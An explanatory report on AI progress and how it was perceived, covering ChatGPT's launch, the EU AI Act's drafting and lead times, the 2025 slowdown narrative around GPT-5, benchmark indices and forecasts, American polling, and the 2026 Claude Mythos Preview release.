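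Experts outside OpenAI were also impressed by what the models could do. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz tested text-davinci-003 on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). It got 50.3% right, compared with 68% for the average human candidate and 25% for guessing, and it reached a passing rate in two of the seven subjects. Bommarito and Katz had spent thousands of hours on related problems over two decades and had not expected it to do so well. They used the model through OpenAI's API, so their surprise was not due to free access or a chat window.

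The growth in use after the launch is further evidence, because people who were only curious would have stopped using ChatGPT within months. But OpenAI replaced the original model with better ones, which weakens this evidence because later users may have stayed for those.

Altman warned in December 2022 that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. But it was good enough for rough drafts, recipes and homework, and school districts including New York City's soon banned it. There probably was a threshold of usefulness, based on the share of everyday requests that got a usable answer. But OpenAI's models had been approaching it since InstructGPT, and people with access could see this happening. On 30 November the public got its first easy access to nearly a year of improvement in usefulness, and experienced it as one step. The Mosaic browser had done something similar for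 the internet in 1993.

No published test compares ChatGPT directly with text-davinci-002 on ordinary users' requests, so no one can say how much of the improvement came in the last few weeks of training and how much had been there since the spring.

### The stronger model that nobody could see

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks. That month the company began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and more than 50 eventually took part. It released the model about seven months later, in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) reports that the company spent six of those months making the model safer, partly with feedback from ChatGPT's users.

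People who first used ChatGPT that winter took it for the frontier of AI, although OpenAI already had a model a generation ahead. Specialists had some idea of this because rumours about GPT-4 were circulating on the day of the launch, but newcomers had little reason to look for them. Anyone who concluded in December that AI could write a passable essay but would fail a professional exam was describing the public products accurately, but OpenAI's unreleased model could already pass one.

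OpenAI also said it spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 partly because it worried that the release would speed up competition between developers and lower safety standards. During those months it released ChatGPT, partly out of fear of rivals, and Google and others accelerated their own plans in response. Holding back GPT-4, the stronger model, did little to slow the race once ChatGPT had become famous.

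OpenAI had originally planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. The public would then have gone from almost no experience of language models straight to GPT-4, and the perceived jump might have been even larger. By releasing the older model first, OpenAI split the change into two steps. The second step brought the larger gain in exam scores, but many users would have found it harder to notice. OpenAI described the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as sometimes subtle in casual conversation and clear only on more complex tasks.

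In their December paper, Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model might pass the bar exam within the next 0 to 18 months. GPT-4 had by then been finished for about four months. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4 later got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, well above the average human candidate.

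## The EU AI Act: a law overtaken while it was being written

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act, a general law for AI, in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The draft had no rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The Council, where ministers of the member states vote, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on a text. The final Act, which includes rules for such models, entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley.

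The usual explanation is that ChatGPT forced a rewrite of the Act. Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* reported that the chatbot was making lawmakers rethink their plan, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) holds that it caught them off guard. The Council's working papers are dated, so readers can check what the drafts contained before November 2022.

### A law about uses

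The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Software that screens job applicants could be high-risk and subject to strict rules, while a spam filter would be subject to almost none.

This works well when a developer builds a system for one purpose and can test it for that purpose. GPT-3 had no single purpose. A customer could use it to rank job applicants or write birthday poems, and under the draft OpenAI would have had few duties in either case. A company that turned the model into a hiring tool would have had to answer for its accuracy and training data, though it knew very little about either.

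This gap already existed when the Commission finished writing. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 eleven months before the proposal, which a summary on the European Parliament's website describes as offering a "single future-proof definition of AI". Soon afterwards, in August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and other groups warned the Commission that the draft did not deal with general-purpose systems, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026).

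### What the drafts contained before ChatGPT

The member state that chairs the Council writes its compromise texts, and the chair changes every six months. Three chairs had redrafted the rules on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out.

| Date | Text | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None specific to it |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | None, unless they give the system a regulated purpose |
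| May 2022 | French draft | Several high-risk requirements, if others might use the system for a high-risk purpose |
| September to November 2022 | Czech drafts | High-risk requirements, but only after the Commission has worked out the details |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for every foundation model, whatever its use |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful |

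The Slovenian draft is the first Council text on general-purpose systems. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) explains that whoever gave such a system a regulated purpose would count as its provider and carry the duties. The accompanying recital, in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), says more bluntly that releasing a general-purpose system should not in itself trigger any requirement. Uuk rightly calls this draft the earliest hint that the use-based structure had a gap, but the draft left that gap open.

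France reversed the approach six months later. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) would have required developers of general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes to manage risks themselves, check their data, keep technical documentation and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The definition included question answering and translation, so it would have covered ChatGPT. But small and medium-sized companies would have been exempt, and larger ones could have avoided these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith.

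Then the Czech drafts loosened the rules again. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022) no longer applied the requirements directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first study the likely effects and then specify in a separate legal act how the requirements should apply. The final version, the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do this. The member states' ambassadors agreed to that text unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December.

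Parliament also began debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying.

### What changed afterwards

In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act proposed to treat any AI that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. The proposal was the most direct reaction to ChatGPT in the process, and it didn't last. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* had warned that politicians might be tempted to rewrite AI laws whenever a new advance caused a lot of hype.

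Parliament chose a more general approach. On 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for amendments that set duties for developers of foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Before releasing a model, whether they sold it alone or inside a product, developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, examine their data for bias and register the model in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's official summary of the vote, gives ChatGPT as an example of such a model.

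ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to general-purpose AI, but a year after its release EU members still disagreed about how to regulate it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, without penalties for developers who withheld information about safety tests. According to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, they thought the law should regulate applications of AI, as the Commission had proposed in 2021, and not the technology itself.

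Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A model is placed in this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the Council had wanted a threshold of 10^26 and Parliament one below 10^25.

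The day after the deal, the law professor Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high because it caught only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini, and one or two others. That was a fair description of December 2023, but a fixed threshold catches more models as training runs grow. If the largest runs use four times as much computing power each year, even a threshold of 10^26 would catch just as many models about twenty months later. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better training methods can produce them with less computing power. The Commission must therefore update the threshold as the technology changes, and it can designate individual models that fall below it.

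General-purpose AI was already in the drafts before ChatGPT launched. But the drafts give little reason to think the Council would have reached the final rules anyway, since its last change before the launch postponed the duties for general-purpose AI. Duties for every such model regardless of use, the computing threshold and a central AI Office to enforce the rules all came after the launch. Uuk's conclusion that ChatGPT made an existing problem "politically impossible to ignore" fits this record well, although Uuk helped shape the provisions and has an interest in presenting the process as a success. GPT-4 and public warnings about AI from prominent researchers, which followed in the spring of 2023, also influenced the rules.

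The rewrite delayed Parliament only slightly. In November 2022 the Council expected Parliament's committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023, and they voted on 11 May.

### How far AI can move during a legislative process

Lead time is the time a protective measure needs between decision and effect. If a quantity doubles every D months, then over a lead time of L months it grows by a factor of

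2^(L/D)

The AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. At METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, AI time horizons would grow roughly 48-fold over that period (2^(39/7)). The law may still have no effect when it enters into force, because its duties start later and the power to enforce them starts later still.

| Milestone | Months since the proposal | Growth at one doubling every seven months |
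|---|---|---|
| Ambassadors agree on the Council's text, November 2022 | 19 | 7-fold |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | 26 | 13-fold |
| Political deal, December 2023 | 32 | 24-fold |
| Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 | 48-fold |
| General-purpose duties apply, August 2025 | 51 | 156-fold |
| Commission can enforce those duties, August 2026 | 63 | 512-fold |

The later figures are probably too low, because doubling was faster in 2024 and 2025. When the Commission made its proposal in April 2021, the best model for which METR has an estimate was still GPT-3, at nine seconds. The general-purpose duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5, whose estimate is two hours and seventeen minutes, about 900 times as long. This increase differs from the table partly because GPT-3 was already almost a year old at the time of the proposal.

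The 900-fold growth matters most for provisions that assume something about what AI can do or who builds it. It matters less for the Act's ban on social scoring, for example, because rating people by their behaviour or character is as much a concern with a weak model as with a strong one.

A government can run the same formula backwards to find when it should begin work on a law. Suppose it wants rules in force by the time models can complete a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours. With a lead time of 39 months, it has to start when models can manage tasks of about 50 minutes. If it also wants to be able to enforce the rules by then, which takes 63 months, it has to start when models can manage less than five minutes. GPT-4 was at about that level in March 2023. Few legislators would see such a system as an urgent reason to prepare for one that can do a week's work.

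### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The history of the AI Act shows both halves of the dilemma. In 2021 language models had few users and few companies depended on them, so strict rules would have met less resistance, but the Commission wrote its rules for other products. By late 2023 everyone in the negotiations was familiar with chatbots, but millions of people used them and European governments had young AI companies of their own to protect. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the technology industry's Brussels lobbying budgets had grown by 16% in two years, to €113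 million.

The first half of Collingridge's dilemma fits this case less well than the second. It assumes that nobody can know enough at the early stage, but GPT-3 already existed when the Commission published its draft, and outside groups explained the gap in the draft four months later. Part of the difficulty was that policymakers couldn't easily recognize how much general-purpose models would matter. They had to take a specialist's word for it until November 2022, when they could try one at home.

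Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasts to solve the problem. The final Act does some of this. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law, and much of the detail on general-purpose models is in a voluntary code of practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped to draft and which was published in July 2025. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but have doubts about enforcement, democratic legitimacy and whether the rules will last. The doubt about legitimacy is hard to avoid with this approach, because it lets officials update rules quickly without a vote by elected members.

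### Faster instruments, and how long they lasted

Other governments responded to ChatGPT much sooner. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and a revised version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. The revision was milder. The draft had required AI-generated content to be accurate, while the final version required providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Chinese officials had a head start because they already had rules for recommendation algorithms and had just completed rules on synthetic media that also covered machine-written text. They also didn't need approval from an independent legislature.

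President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. Two days later, the United Kingdom opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The British government also announced an institute to test new models, though its access to them depended on developers' cooperation. In *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, Haber (2024) described the Act as pre-empted by the American and British moves. Neither was a comprehensive law, but both came while the EU was still negotiating.

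President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. Biden had been able to act quickly because he did not need Congress, which also meant that a successor with different views could cancel the order alone. Speed alone did not make measures short-lived in these cases. The British institute had no law behind it either, but the government that took over in 2024 wanted to keep it, and it continued as the AI Security Institute. China's measures were also introduced quickly, and they lasted because the same party remained in power.

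The AI Act is much harder to repeal, since both Parliament and the Council would have to agree, but in July 2026 they agreed to delay parts of it. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, which cautions against reading the change as a general pause. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes.

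The use-based rules at the core of the Commission's draft will therefore first apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission had left out, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after the powers began. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It is too early to know whether these powers will change what developers do.

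### The case for waiting

The Act's history can also be used to argue for starting later. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft quickly, by the end of 2022 it would have had a new law that placed no duties on the developers of the most important AI systems, and legislators are usually reluctant to reopen a law they have just passed. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) regards it as fortunate that ChatGPT came out while Parliament was still deliberating and could still change the draft.

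The rules of December 2023 measure a model's power by the computing used to train it. Reasoning models, which arrived a month after the Act entered into force, owe part of their ability to extra computing used while they answer, which this measure does not count. If legislators had waited another year, they might have chosen a different measure, but later advances might equally have made that one outdated.

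But the EU could add rules for ChatGPT in 2023 only because it was already negotiating a bill. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT's launch to propose one, and the process had taken the same 39 months, the law would have entered into force around the end of February 2026. With the same twelve months' notice, the duties for general-purpose AI models would have started in early 2027, about nineteen months later than they did. Public attention might have sped up a bill written after ChatGPT, so nineteen months is closer to an upper estimate than a prediction.

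The argument for waiting is much stronger for specific numbers and definitions, which can easily be wrong, than for the staff and legal powers that any set of rules would need. In July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, the AI Office had more than 125 employees, still short of the 140 or more that the EU had planned. A government that waits until it knows exactly what to regulate still has to hire the staff afterwards.

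## The slowdown story of 2025, and who underestimated AI

The European Commission overlooked language models in 2021, when few people had used one. By August 2025, hundreds of millions of people had. GPT-5, released that month, scored almost exactly what Epoch AI's trend line predicts for that date, but many commentators wrongly concluded that progress had stopped.

The disappointment soon reached Washington. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of job losses were overhyped. Obsolete quotes the AI safety advocate Dave Kasten, who was struck by how many people in the capital already treated GPT-5 as a failure. It also links this view to Trump's decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. That link is doubtful because Nvidia had announced in July, before GPT-5 came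 out, that the government would grant the licences. GPT-5 more likely gave officials a new argument for a policy they already favoured.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4

New Scientist reported that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked the reporter which benchmarks he meant, he named two. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

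GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4's score by at most 14 points on the first test and 33 on the second, so another leap of the same size was impossible. The gain on the programming test looks larger when measured by failures, since GPT-5 failed a fifth as many problems as GPT-4. Harder tests left more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

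Epoch AI compared the two generations on benchmarks that were prominent in each period and that the older model had struggled with, and found dramatic improvements both times. Epoch AI admits that its choice of tests was subjective, and picking tests the older model did badly on is bound to produce large gains. But it chose tests this way for both generations, so its comparison is fairer than one that uses the same nearly saturated tests throughout.

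METR's time horizons, which have no maximum score, grew 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They doubled every 6.6 months on average in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second, so progress on this measure was slightly faster in the second period even though the total gain was smaller.

### Why the improvement was hard to notice

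GPT-4 held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for almost a year. Nine more models then set records before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 but only 2.5 more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Reviewers compared GPT-5 with the best models they could already use, and it was a small improvement over those.

The two largest steps in that series came in September and December 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, each raised the record by more than six points. OpenAI announced their successor, o3, that December. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5", and that it would have seemed more worthy of the name than the model that later received it.

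Frequent releases explain reviewers' reaction better than ordinary users' reaction. Before GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT was GPT-4o, and the versions Epoch AI tested scored about 129. Someone who had only used the default could therefore have moved overnight to a model that scored about 20 points higher.

Most of that gain was probably useless for everyday requests. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 questions a week and the share of usable answers rises from 50% to 90%. Bad answers fall by eight a week. A second improvement of the same size, measured by the odds of a usable answer, raises the share to almost 99% but prevents fewer than two more. Meanwhile, a programmer with harder problems may see a model go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the result as a technology "underwhelming in daily use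 and terrifying in its trajectory".

Some improvements don't affect the answers, so a person typing a short question into a chat window wouldn't notice them. GPT-5 could take in about twelve times as much text at once as GPT-4, and developers paid less than a tenth as much for the same amount of input.

People may also be using a weaker version than the one in the headlines. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's version for quick replies, scored 143.6 on the index, 15 points below the full GPT-5.5. The trend line had passed that level in February 2025, so anyone who judged AI by the quick version was seeing frontier performance from more than a year earlier.

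OpenAI had also raised expectations that no model was likely to meet. Sam Altman said GPT-5 had scared him and compared using it to having an adviser with a PhD in any subject. The company then removed its older models without warning, had technical faults during the launch and didn't make clear which model was answering. Even so, Altman told journalists soon afterwards that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled.

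People also had reasonable grounds for doubt. METR had recently run an experiment in which AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down, even though the programmers thought they were working faster. Other METR research found that AI-written code could pass automated tests and still need a lot more work. Both findings gave readers a reason to distrust benchmark scores as a measure of usefulness, but neither shows that progress had slowed.

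### What Reddit users complained about

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured how Reddit users reacted to new AI models, using 668,063 posts written in 20 AI forums between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model identified which AI systems each post mentioned and labelled the tone as positive, neutral or negative. To check the labels, three people rated 150 of the posts, and the model's labels scored 0.82 against theirs, where 1 is perfect.

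The researchers then compared equal periods before and after each release, using only posts that mentioned a single model. After GPT-5 came out, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study.

Much of the anger was about losing GPT-4o. Some users had grown attached to it as a companion, while others had built it into their writing or programming and found that their usual methods no longer worked. Complaints that performance had declined also rose sharply, so the backlash was partly about quality. The mood improved when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November, although its index score was no higher than GPT-5's.

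Epoch AI's scores make it possible to compare these reactions with the models' measured ability.

| Release | Index score compared with the previous record | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | −3.0 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5, March 2025 | +2.0 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | −4.0 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
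| Claude 4.1, August 2025 | −3.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | +2.5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |

Claude 4 had the warmest reception in the study, yet it was four points below the record. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute its success largely to Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic made generally available at the same time. Much of the anger at R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, came from people who couldn't reach its overloaded servers. Posts about R1 rose from 119 to 2,253.

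Five releases are too few to rule out a link between ability and reception, and Reddit's AI forums attract more enthusiasts than the general public does. But the long-run figures suggest the same thing. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while its models improved greatly. The reception of a new model is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

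### How the index compares models that took different tests

Epoch AI's index avoids some of these problems because it depends only on test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assign each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that the model's score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

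This is the same S-shaped curve as in chess ratings, with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number *a* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. It is higher when the tasks are closer in difficulty.

The method can compare models that have no test in common. For example, suppose a is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, and a new model scores 50% on the hard test. A third model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, the third model is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the new model is 4 units ahead of the old one.

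Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer program searches for the values of a, C and D that come closest to reproducing them all at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The method uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it, so the straight line in the results is not built into the method. The weakest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that involves images, probably because developers concentrate on different skills. The top of the scale is also uncertain, because few models have done well on the newest benchmarks and the difficulty of those benchmarks is therefore hard to estimate.

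### A trend that was getting steeper

The trend that GPT-5 matched so closely rose about 14 points a year, compared with 6 before reasoning models.

If the trend from before reasoning models had continued, it would have reached about 138 when GPT-5 came out and would not have reached GPT-5's score of 150 until the middle of 2027. GPT-5 was almost two years ahead of that trend, so progress had sped up, even though many people were hearing that it had slowed down and GPT-5 seemed to confirm a stall.

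Epoch AI's April 2026 study found an acceleration in three of its four measures. More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so the researchers repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between records and reached the same conclusion. They could not determine the exact rate, because several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as two straight lines. The fourth measure may have shown no acceleration because developers had not been training models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

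Epoch AI is also cautious about the cause. Reasoning models arrived in the same few months that developers began using more computing power for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

The slowdown story had some short-term basis. Between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, the record rose by only 3.2 points, or about 7 points a year, half the trend rate. But individual scores are uncertain by two or three points, so a six-month lull of that size is weak evidence of a slowdown. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had brought the record back to the trend line. Someone judging the trend in August 2025 had only six record-setting reasoning models to consider, and could reasonably have said it was too early to know whether the faster pace would last.

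### Forecasters who expected too little

Forecasters faced the same uncertainty. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

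| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
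| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd's predictions for the two benchmarks were more optimistic than most, but both were far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial. On an S-shaped curve, it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

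Forecasting a rate midway between the two trends was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty. On the index, that forecast would have been about 10 points a year instead of 14. After 21 months, it would have been 7 points too low, or half a year behind. That error is much smaller than some in the table, so Todd's first reason can't explain all the errors there.

The misses are also less independent than they look, because anyone who failed to foresee how well reasoning models would do in mathematics and programming was bound to get several of these questions wrong. And the period Todd scored began shortly after progress had sped up, so cautious forecasts were likely to do badly.

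Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems that automate their own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace it described. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At that pace, a development the scenario expected after 12 months would take 16. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

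Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Someone who looked only at the economy would have had little reason to think the forecasts had failed.

### What the public knew, expected and wanted

The research centre AP-NORC polled 2,140 Americans in late September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

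These answers suggest that the public had noticed AI's progress, but they don't prove that people understood it. Someone can want AI to slow down because they worry about jobs or deepfakes without knowing what the latest models can do.

People can also want AI to slow down without being surprised by its pace. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist in which 71% of Americans said AI was evolving too quickly, but only 51% said it was evolving faster than they had expected. So at least a fifth of Americans thought AI was evolving too quickly, but not faster than they had expected.

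Public opinion was steadier than the news. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% were a year later, while in between the press went from reporting a stall to reporting an upheaval. Views on the pace of AI also seem to have been stable within 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% gave that answer in February, close to AP-NORC's figure in September. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Wording may also affect the results, since YouGov (2026) got 71% in early May and a lower figure from a similar question about three weeks later.

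The best evidence on what people expect comes from an Anthropic survey, which put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of the company's own employees in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), but they disagreed about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Employed members of the public thought AI would be able to do an average of 28% of their own work by then, while the staff said 75%.

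The public's expectations were high too. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public, which is still about twice the usual American growth rate. People might not have predicted 5.4% if asked directly, since the researchers derived that figure from their other answers.

Experience at work may explain part of the gap. Among people who used AI in their jobs, 59% of Anthropic's staff but 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The staff work on software and research, where AI has improved most, and can often use new models first. They also chose to work for an AI company and have an interest in its success. Todd's results give some reason to take the staff seriously, because company leaders had recently been only a little too optimistic.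 But OpenAI's staff badly misjudged how popular ChatGPT would be, so inside knowledge of a model is not enough to predict its effects on everyone else.

Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The staff seemed to differ from the public mainly in how capable they expected AI to become, and much less in what they thought those capabilities would lead to.

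By the autumn of 2026, public indifference could not easily explain why the United States was slow to legislate on AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

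## Claude Mythos Preview and Washington's reversal in 2026

In 2026 the US president and his agencies changed course on AI without waiting for Congress, mainly in reaction to one model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to go on general sale. Only selected companies and agencies could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. Until then the Trump administration had opposed most regulation of AI models. Less than ten weeks after the announcement, it barred foreigners from using Mythos's successors.

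How one judges this reversal depends partly on the size of the jump. Officials' surprise is easier to excuse if Mythos was far ahead of the trend than if the trend had been pointing towards it for months.

### How far above the trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates AI models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives doubling times of eight months, estimated in November 2025, and 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026 for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

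AISI could not say exactly how far above the earlier trend the two models were. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, so the test was close to saturated. AISI also left open whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

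Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale, as the ECI does for general ability. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

Anthropic measured general ability with its own version of the ECI, which uses a different set of benchmarks. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models. That line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of it. Anthropic's next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos, scored only one point above the same line.

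A fourth analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, published in May, used only public figures that allow comparison with other models. Its pooled estimate put Mythos less than a month ahead in cyber ability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Mythos Preview's lead | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cyber ability | 0.75 months | 1.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 7 months | 3 months |
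| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability | 1 to 2 months | – |
| Anthropic | General ability, compared with its own models | 5 months | – |

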